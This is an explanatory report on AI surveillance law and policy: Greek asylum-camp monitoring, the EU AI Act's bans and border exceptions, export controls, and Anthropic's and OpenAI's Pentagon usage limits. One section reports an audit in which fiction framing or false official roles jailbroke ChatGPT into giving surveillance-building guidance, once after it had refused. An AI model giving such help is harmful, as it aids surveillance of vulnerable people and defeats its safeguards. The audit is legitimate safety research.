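The Fourth Geneva Convention also limits what an occupying army may do. It allows security measures that a war makes necessary but protects the population's basic rights. Israel argues that the convention doesn't formally apply because the territories are disputed, not occupied. The International Court of Justice and the UN Security Council disagree.

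Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court against military decisions, but searches of Wolf Pack don't require a judge's approval. Alek Schott had a dashcam recording to support his lawsuit in Texas. But if a soldier turns a Hebron resident back at a checkpoint, the resident would first have to find out which record, or missing record, led to that decision.

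## European law on migration AI and the Greek camp surveillance systems

People in Greece's island asylum camps must also pass a biometric check to reach the place where they live. Unlike Hebron's residents, they are protected by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an independent regulator investigate and fine a ministry. The Greek regulator did so in 2024. The EU's AI Act took effect later that year, but its rules for most migration systems don't apply until December 2027 or later.

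### What Hyperion and Centaur record

Greece opened the first of its five "closed controlled access centers" on Samos in September 2021, after an agreement with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The others are on Lesvos, Chios, Leros and Kos. The Ministry of Migration and Asylum runs two systems to monitor the centers, according to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Ministry of Migration and Asylum receives administrative fine*.

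Hyperion controls the gates. Asylum seekers scan a radio-chip card and then a fingerprint. Camp employees and aid workers use the same gates with their own cards. The regulator calls this two-factor authentication, which suggests a one-to-one check that the fingerprint belongs to the cardholder. Such a check carries little risk of a false match, but it can still produce a dated record of every time a resident leaves or returns.

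Centaur covers the camps and the ground around them with cameras and drones. Its software analyzes movement, and the official description includes "Artificial Intelligence Behavioral Analytics," meaning software meant to infer what people are doing. Camp managers have ordinary reasons to want both systems, such as spotting a fight early or knowing who is inside during a fire. The official description doesn't list the behaviors that trigger an alert, so it is hard to tell whether Centaur detects fires and fights or tracks individuals.

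### The 2024 decision and what followed

The regulator learned of Centaur at the end of 2021. In February 2022 the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, the Hellenic League for Human Rights, HIAS Greece and the academic Niovi Vavoula filed a complaint about both systems, according to HIAS's *The Hellenic Data Protection Authority Fines the Ministry of Migration and Asylum* (2024). A European Parliament committee asked the regulator about border surveillance, and the UN refugee agency's Greek office wrote to it that July. The news outlet Solomon had reported that the ministry designed the systems without the required privacy protections, according to its article *Heavy fine for the Ministry of Migration's surveillance systems* (2024).

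The GDPR requires an organization to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organization has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. The timing matters because a ministry that has already bought the cameras is unlikely to choose a less intrusive option.

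On April 2, 2024, the regulator ruled that the ministry's assessments were "substantially incomplete and limited in scope" and that the ministry had not cooperated with the investigation. It also found serious shortcomings in the ministry's compliance with other parts of the GDPR. It fined the ministry €175,000, the highest fine on a Greek public body. *Greek Ministry of Asylum and Migration face a record-breaking €175,000 fine*, from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, attributes €100,000 of the fine to the failed assessments, which leaves €75,000 for the lack of cooperation.

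A fine is a weak deterrent for a ministry because taxpayers pay it. The regulator's order to comply with the GDPR within three months could have had more effect, although it did not require the ministry to switch anything off. Homo Digitalis calculated that the three months ended on July 2, 2024, and the next day it asked the regulator whether the ministry had complied. In May 2025 it published a report with I Have Rights, a group that works with people in the Samos camp. They found that the ministry was still violating the order there (Homo Digitalis (2025)), and one resident said of the fingerprinting that "no one explains it."

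Homo Digitalis helped bring the complaint, so it is not neutral about compliance, and its report covers only one of the five camps. But the GDPR requires organizations that collect people's data to tell them why, and residents are good witnesses to whether anyone told them.

The regulator has also investigated the Greek police's portable face and fingerprint scanners and the coast guard's software for monitoring social media. It hoped to finish both cases in September 2025, according to Homo Digitalis' *We spoke to POLITICO about our work*. The police scanners resemble Mobile Fortify, the app US immigration agents use, but in Greece an authority outside the police can demand the files.

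### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some uses of AI throughout the EU since February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, gives the current text. Three of the bans matter for border agencies:

- Nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.
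- Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person.
- Police may not use live face recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed serious crimes.

Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use of live face recognition, though in an emergency they may request it up to 24 hours after starting. Checking strangers' immigration status is not among the exceptions to the ban, but the ban might not cover an app like ICE's. The act defines remote identification as happening without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance, and an agent with a phone usually stands in front of the person.

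The bans are weaker at the border. The European Commission treats live face recognition at a border crossing as high-risk, so agencies that meet certain duties may use it. The ban on software that infers emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so border guards may also use AI lie detectors under the high-risk rules. Software that estimates from someone's internet searches whether they plan to migrate illegally is also legal, unless it amounts to banned crime prediction or to "social scoring," the rating of people's general behavior.

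### Which border systems are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its section on migration covers lie detectors, risk assessments of individual travelers, tools that help decide asylum or visa applications, and systems that detect, recognize or identify people. Makers of these systems must manage their risks, check their training data and document how they work, among other duties.

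The Commission put draft guidelines on high-risk systems out for consultation on May 19, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Its examples for migration show how much depends on what a system is for:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A tower that alerts a patrol to people approaching the border | A forecast of migration flows that identifies nobody |
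| A system that tracks people at sea so that a ship can intercept them | A system that finds people at sea only so that rescuers can reach them |
| Camp software that tracks identified people and alerts staff | Camp software that reports only a crowd surge or a loud disturbance |
| Software that flags a named traveler because of an unusually long drive | Software that flags the vehicle for a technical inspection |

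Centaur could fall on either side of the third row, depending on whether its behavioral analytics track individuals. Hyperion is also hard to classify. The act's section on biometrics excludes one-to-one checks, as Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) shows. But the section on migration exempts only the verification of travel documents, and a camp card is arguably not a travel document. A simple fingerprint reader might not count as AI.

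The license plate examples leave a loophole. The Commission says that flagging a vehicle is not a judgment about a person, even if border guards then routinely check the passengers. A European agency could therefore copy the US Border Patrol's search for odd journeys and avoid the high-risk rules by sending every flagged car to "technical inspection," though drivers would hardly notice the difference.

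The act deals better with mission creep. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on its maker's duties. A border agency that bought rescue software and used it to intercept boats would have to show that the software met the high-risk rules. The original maker would have to share technical documents and known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The EU spelled out this opt-out in more detail in 2026, and it could suit a humanitarian group that makes forecasting tools.

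### Impact assessments and human oversight

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who the system will affect, what harm it could do and how people will supervise it. A ministry may reuse parts of its GDPR assessment to avoid duplicate work, but if the Greek ministry had reused its 2024 assessments, it would have carried their gaps into the new document.

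Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, override a result and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people also have to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As with follow-up checks on flagged vehicles, the second confirmation adds little if it is not independent of the first, for instance if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and agrees without checking.

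Police and migration authorities can skip this two-person check where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The lawmakers' explanation, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives only the "specificities" of these fields as the reason. It also says that the person operating the system can be one of the two reviewers and that software can log both confirmations automatically, which makes the check sound fairly easy. A small border post with one trained officer on duty at night has a good reason for the exemption, but a large airport doesn't.

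### A register that the public can't see

*Article 49* of the EU AI Act requires agencies and companies to register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access.

The closed entries are also shorter. Unlike the full list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, they leave out what data a system uses, how it works, and the summaries of both impact assessments. *Annex II*, a copy of the list by the rights group Statewatch, marks the items that don't apply to police and border systems.

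If a company decides its border product is exempt from the high-risk rules, it must still register the product, but the entry is not public and leaves out the reason for the exemption. Regulators can ask the company for its reasoning, but rights groups can't. The US government is more open on this point, since ICE's public entry for Mobile Fortify named the vendor and showed that its tests were unfinished.

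The Greek regulator would probably have access to the closed register, but the groups that complained about Centaur and Hyperion would not, so an entry there would not have helped them discover either system.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. In Europe, the act would therefore not cover a targeting system like Maven or Lavender, or a database that only an army or intelligence service uses. Article 2 also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, so the act would not cover a project like the Georgia Tech simulations until someone put the models to practical use.

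The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sells the same tower to an army and to border guards, the guards' use still falls under the act. But the act leaves national security to each government, and a ministry could describe a border system as a security measure to avoid oversight. The Greek camps already combine asylum administration with what the government calls electronic and physical security.

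### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to migration systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by 16 months. The stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026)).

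| What the rule covers | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 5 bans on crime prediction, face scraping and live face recognition | In force since February 2, 2025 |
| High-risk migration systems that are new or significantly redesigned | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems already on the market and meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |
| AI in large EU databases, if it enters service before August 2, 2027 | December 31, 2030 |

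A manufacturer that sells one surveillance tower before December 2027 may keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change. Public authorities would still have to comply by August 2030. If Centaur is high-risk and the ministry doesn't significantly redesign it, the ministry will have until then to comply, almost nine years after the Samos camp opened.

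The last row covers shared systems such as the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards across Europe use to look up wanted people and entry bans. Springlex's *Annex X Union legislative acts on large-scale it systems* (2024) lists that system first. The longer deadline is understandable because many countries have to change these databases together, but it also means that some of the systems with records on the most people will be among the last to comply.

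### Frontex and the arguments over the exceptions

According to the Mixed Migration Centre, Frontex, the EU's border agency, has worked with defense contractors and AI developers on surveillance and is particularly interested in predicting where to intercept people. The AI Act applies to Frontex, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, enforces it. If Frontex uses a drone's software to track people for an interception, the software counts as high-risk under the Act, even on the high seas. A forecast of how many people will arrive next month is not high-risk, although Frontex could use it to decide where to fly the drone.

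Frontex's main argument for AI is efficiency. A 2021 RAND Europe study for the agency concluded that AI could help border agencies work more efficiently and adapt faster, but that technical and other barriers stood in the way. Governments defend the closed register on the grounds that smugglers could use a public one to learn which equipment guards which route. CBP withholds records about its license plate readers for much the same reason. The military exclusion also reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

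The secrecy argument is convincing for camera positions and alert thresholds, but much weaker for a system's name, its purpose and a summary of its impact assessment. Smugglers gain little from knowing that a camp has a fingerprint gate, since everyone who lives there uses it.

Critics argue that the exceptions remove protection from the people who most need it, because migrants often can't vote and may fear complaining to the government that will decide their case. The Mixed Migration Centre objects that the act does not treat forecasting tools, fingerprint scanners and biometric identification as high-risk. The objection is largely right about forecasting tools but too broad about biometric identification, since the act lists live face recognition at a crossing as high-risk. The act's preamble also says that governments may not use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to send people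 back to danger (*Recital 60*), but a preamble guides judges without creating duties.

In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities jointly called for a general ban on facial recognition in public places, which would have allowed none of the exceptions in Article 5. More recently, the European Data Protection Supervisor raised concerns about a Commission plan to give Europol, the EU's police agency, more data in the name of fighting migrant smuggling. Homo Digitalis and its allies called for the plan's rejection, warning that it would allow mass data sharing with Frontex and countries outside the EU.

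### Export controls on surveillance technology

The Mixed Migration Centre points out that the AI Act does not stop European companies from selling surveillance systems abroad, even ones that the EU bans at home. A separate law, Regulation 2021/821, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which it defines as goods, software and technology that can serve both civilian and military purposes. This definition is narrower than the one used in most debates about surveillance.

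The regulation took effect in September 2021 and added rules for cyber-surveillance products, which are specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. Companies need a license to export products on the EU's control list. They also need one for unlisted products if their government tells them a buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that learns of such a use on its own must report it to the government.

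In December 2022 The New York Times reported that the Greek government had acknowledged licensing Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar, a country with a record of political repression. Predator is spyware that lets its operator read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Greece had issued the licenses in November 2021, two months after the new regulation took effect.

The licensing requirement worked in this case, because Intellexa had to ask for permission. The weakness was that one national government made the decision, and no EU body could veto it. The maker of a face recognition camera that hangs openly over a checkpoint might not even need a license, because the camera is neither clearly covert nor clearly a device for extracting telecommunications data.

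## Limits that AI companies set on surveillance use

The EU's AI Act leaves purely military AI to national governments, and US courts have not settled whether agencies may buy location data without a warrant. Where the law is missing or unclear, a supplier's contract can be one of the few written limits on how a government uses AI. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from its supply chain after the company insisted on two such limits.

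### What language models add

An ordinary database can join two records that share an identifier, such as a plate number. Police reports, chat messages and phone call transcripts often share no identifier. A large language model, which learns to read and write from huge amounts of text, could still connect a report about a blue van outside a church with a message offering the driver a bed for the night. It could then summarize everything it found about the driver.

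Agencies have long collected more of this material than their staff could read. If an agency held 10,000 words on each of a million people, an analyst reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes per person. Reading everything would take about 670,000 hours, a year's work for more than 300 people. A language model would process the same text as roughly 13 billion tokens (word fragments), which would cost $13,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The model would make mistakes, so staff would still have to check the people it flagged.

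Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug software for finding human rights demonstrations on social media (Hussain, 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*).

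### Google's principles, 2018 to 2025

Google was the first large AI company to publicly face the question of limits on surveillance use. In 2018 it decided to leave the Pentagon's Project Maven, and the contract ended the following year. In June 2018 it also published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms."

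In February 2025 Google removed that list of forbidden uses. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any particular product. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Their argument may be right, but the change also showed that published principles do little to bind a company, because it can rewrite them without anyone's consent, whereas changing a contract requires the other side to agree.

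### The two uses Anthropic refused

According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

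That fall the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that lawmakers did not have AI surveillance in mind when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also considered Claude too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

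On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," and said the department had other suppliers, which would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

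The government mainly argues that elected officials, acting under the law, should decide how the military uses its tools. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department but wanted to exclude two broad kinds of use in advance. Hegseth also said that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026). If existing law already covered everything in the ban, the ban would have prohibited nothing new, but it would have given a supplier grounds to dispute whether a particular program broke the contract, perhaps during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception.

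The claim that such surveillance is already illegal is also weaker for purchased data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, has said it needs no warrant to buy such data, so Anthropic's limit would have prohibited something that at least part of the Pentagon considers lawful.

### The punishment and the two court rulings

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. In court, government lawyers described a much narrower measure that let contractors use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk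 "Designation"*, a legal summary.

The Pentagon was still negotiating on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, when Michael emailed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the two sides were "very close" on contract language. The next day, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition and announced that the company would sue (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

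Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). One law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on August 27 that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the government, and had penalized it without first giving it a chance to respond. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo. Lin also noted that officials kept discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

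The other law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had shown that it could not switch off a deployed model, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. According to Huamani's AP report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), he wrote that officials "reasonably feared" a redesign that would stop Claude from performing national security tasks.

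Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage," whereas Anthropic had openly stated its limits. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern is reasonable, because every AI company decides during training what its models will refuse to do, so the majority's reading could apply to any of them.

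The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. After Lin's decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so even a complete victory would protect Anthropic from punishment without obliging the Pentagon to accept its limits.

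### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three red lines: no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract also lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes," the kind of clause Anthropic had refused. OpenAI argued that technical controls protect better than usage policies. It keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own safety software there, which it says lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.

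OpenAI's original contract with the Pentagon restricted only the use of "private information," which left out personal data from commercial brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI staff at first denied the gap. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reported that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement did not permit analysis of bulk data on Americans bought from brokers, and that Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this." Mulligan's statement seems to conflict with the Defense Intelligence Agency's position.

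On March 2, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment to its agreement with the Pentagon. The main clause bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," and from "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of them, including with personal data that the government has bought. OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

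The amendment closed the most obvious gap, but critics doubt it closed all of them. Tech Policy Press asked how a ban on "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance applies to Americans whose records happen to be in a large dataset. Suppose an analyst asks the model to find smugglers among millions of purchased phone locations. The model would read Americans' records too, but the analyst could say the smugglers were the only intended targets. CBP's search for odd journeys similarly records every driver to find a few.

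The NSA exclusion is also narrow. It probably doesn't apply to Northern Command, which combines military and DHS data on the southern border, because Northern Command is a combat command and not an intelligence agency. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" had raised further questions about the company's willingness to do the government's bidding. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown welcomed the new wording but argued that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar.

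### What ChatGPT helps people build

Most people who use a chatbot have no such contract, so the main barrier is whether the model refuses. In an audit reported in October 2026, Hussain sent 110 requests for help with surveillance or related tasks to the free, logged-out version of ChatGPT between March and May of that year. Half were plain requests, and half used jailbreaks, which are tricks such as presenting the request as fiction or claiming an official role. Hussain read every response and counted it as compliant if it gave substantive guidance.

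ChatGPT complied with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73%). Hussain then repeated the 22 failed plain requests with a standard jailbreak text in front, and eight of them succeeded.

| Type of request | Requests | Compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that combine several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 92% |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 71% |
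| Inferring private traits, such as health or politics | 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance code | 17 | 65% |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

ChatGPT refused disinformation requests most often, perhaps because they sound harmful, while a request for a camera network sounds like ordinary engineering. In one case it declined to help suppress political dissidents but then described how a system for doing so would work. Of the 40 jailbreak responses that complied, 35 did not mention any legal or ethical concern or any less intrusive alternative.

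These percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error and kept the jailbreak methods that worked. The two halves also covered different scenarios, so the 13-point gap does not measure the effect of the jailbreaks. Some requests were close to legitimate work, such as a system for monitoring truck drivers' fatigue. Only one person coded the responses, though two AI models agreed with that coding 84.5% to 95.5% of the time. OpenAI does not disclose which model version the public site uses, and the version may have changed since May.

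Hussain acknowledges that much of the advice can probably be found scattered across manuals and forums. A skilled engineer would gain little from it, but a police force or government without such engineers might gain more. The study did not compare ChatGPT with a web search, so it can't show how much more.

### Who can see a violation

Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon broke the company's terms. The version of Claude for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Microsoft had a similar problem with Unit 8200, because it couldn't open the files the unit stored.

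OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation because it runs classifiers, programs that sort requests and responses into allowed and forbidden. But a request to summarize a file on a foreign officer looks much the same as a request to summarize one on a teacher in Ohio. The file may not record the person's citizenship or where the agency got the data. And if OpenAI did find a violation on a classified network, it might not be able to tell the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that layers of secrecy and technical design would hinder anyone trying to understand the effects of military AI.

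The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for companies to enforce their limits with technical controls. Unlike a written promise, a classifier that blocks requests can stop a military system from working. Under the majority's reading, a company's power to block requests could itself count as a supply chain risk, even though the Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's controls for now.

### Whom the terms protect

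Neither company's limits cover everyone whom a border agency or army might watch.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's amended agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Americans | "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Surveillance prohibited | "Mass" surveillance | Any "deliberate" tracking or monitoring |
| Purchased data | Amodei's main example of the danger | Named in the clause |
| Company's view of violations | None | Through classifiers in the cloud |

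In US surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and associations. The term excludes migrants who have just crossed the Rio Grande, students on visas, and undocumented workers who have lived in Chicago for 20 years. OpenAI's clause therefore appears to let the military use OpenAI's models to track these people, as long as it obeys the law. In his public statement, Amodei opposes "mass domestic surveillance," which could include surveillance of foreigners living in the United States, but the terms in the court record protect only Americans. Both companies also allow lawful surveillance abroad, so neither promise would protect a foreign population under military occupation.

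AI companies have a reason to draw the line at surveillance of US citizens and residents. Intelligence agencies exist partly to watch foreigners, and US law has long given citizens and residents more protection from those agencies. But software that reads phone records from El Paso can't easily separate citizens from everyone else. To comply, an agency would first have to establish people's status, which means collecting more information about all of them.

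OpenAI's wording is broader in one respect because it protects individual Americans as well as whole populations. The scope of Anthropic's wording depends on the meaning of "mass," and it is unclear from the published terms whether following 1,000 people would qualify.

Pentagon contracts also don't bind the agencies in most of the earlier cases, because CBP and ICE belong to DHS, which buys its own software. DHS leaders blocked access to Anthropic's tools after Trump's order, so Anthropic's ordinary usage policy no longer restricted anyone there.

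### When a competitor takes the work

A company that refuses a use can stop it only if no other supplier will take its place. Palantir replaced Google on Maven, and Unit 8200 reportedly moved its archive to Amazon. After Flock paused its pilot programs with CBP, the Border Patrol still had its own cameras. Hegseth made the same point when he told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

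Refusal still has some effect. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which had been the only AI model on some classified networks. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. The public argument also probably pushed OpenAI to add the clause on purchased data, so the Pentagon accepted a written limit close to one of the two it had punished Anthropic for demanding. But OpenAI also agreed to "all lawful purposes," which leaves more room for the government's reading of the law. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater," and he later apologized for the memo's tone.

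The punishment may make other companies less willing to refuse Pentagon demands. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to penalties for refusing them, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### Laws that could replace private terms

A statute would bind every agency it covered, whichever company supplied the model. If the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act had become law, "all lawful uses" would have excluded buying location data without a court order, which would have narrowed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But the act would not have stopped an agency from using a language model on records it already held.

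Existing law is better suited to controlling how surveillance systems are used than to controlling advice on building them. Hussain notes that the EU's AI Act restricts deployed systems, such as live face recognition, but may not cover a chatbot that explains how to build one. Hussain suggests requiring companies to test whether their models give working instructions for systems the law prohibits, and to publish the results. Such a rule would have to distinguish prohibited systems from ordinary engineering, since the same instructions could be used for a shopping center's security cameras.
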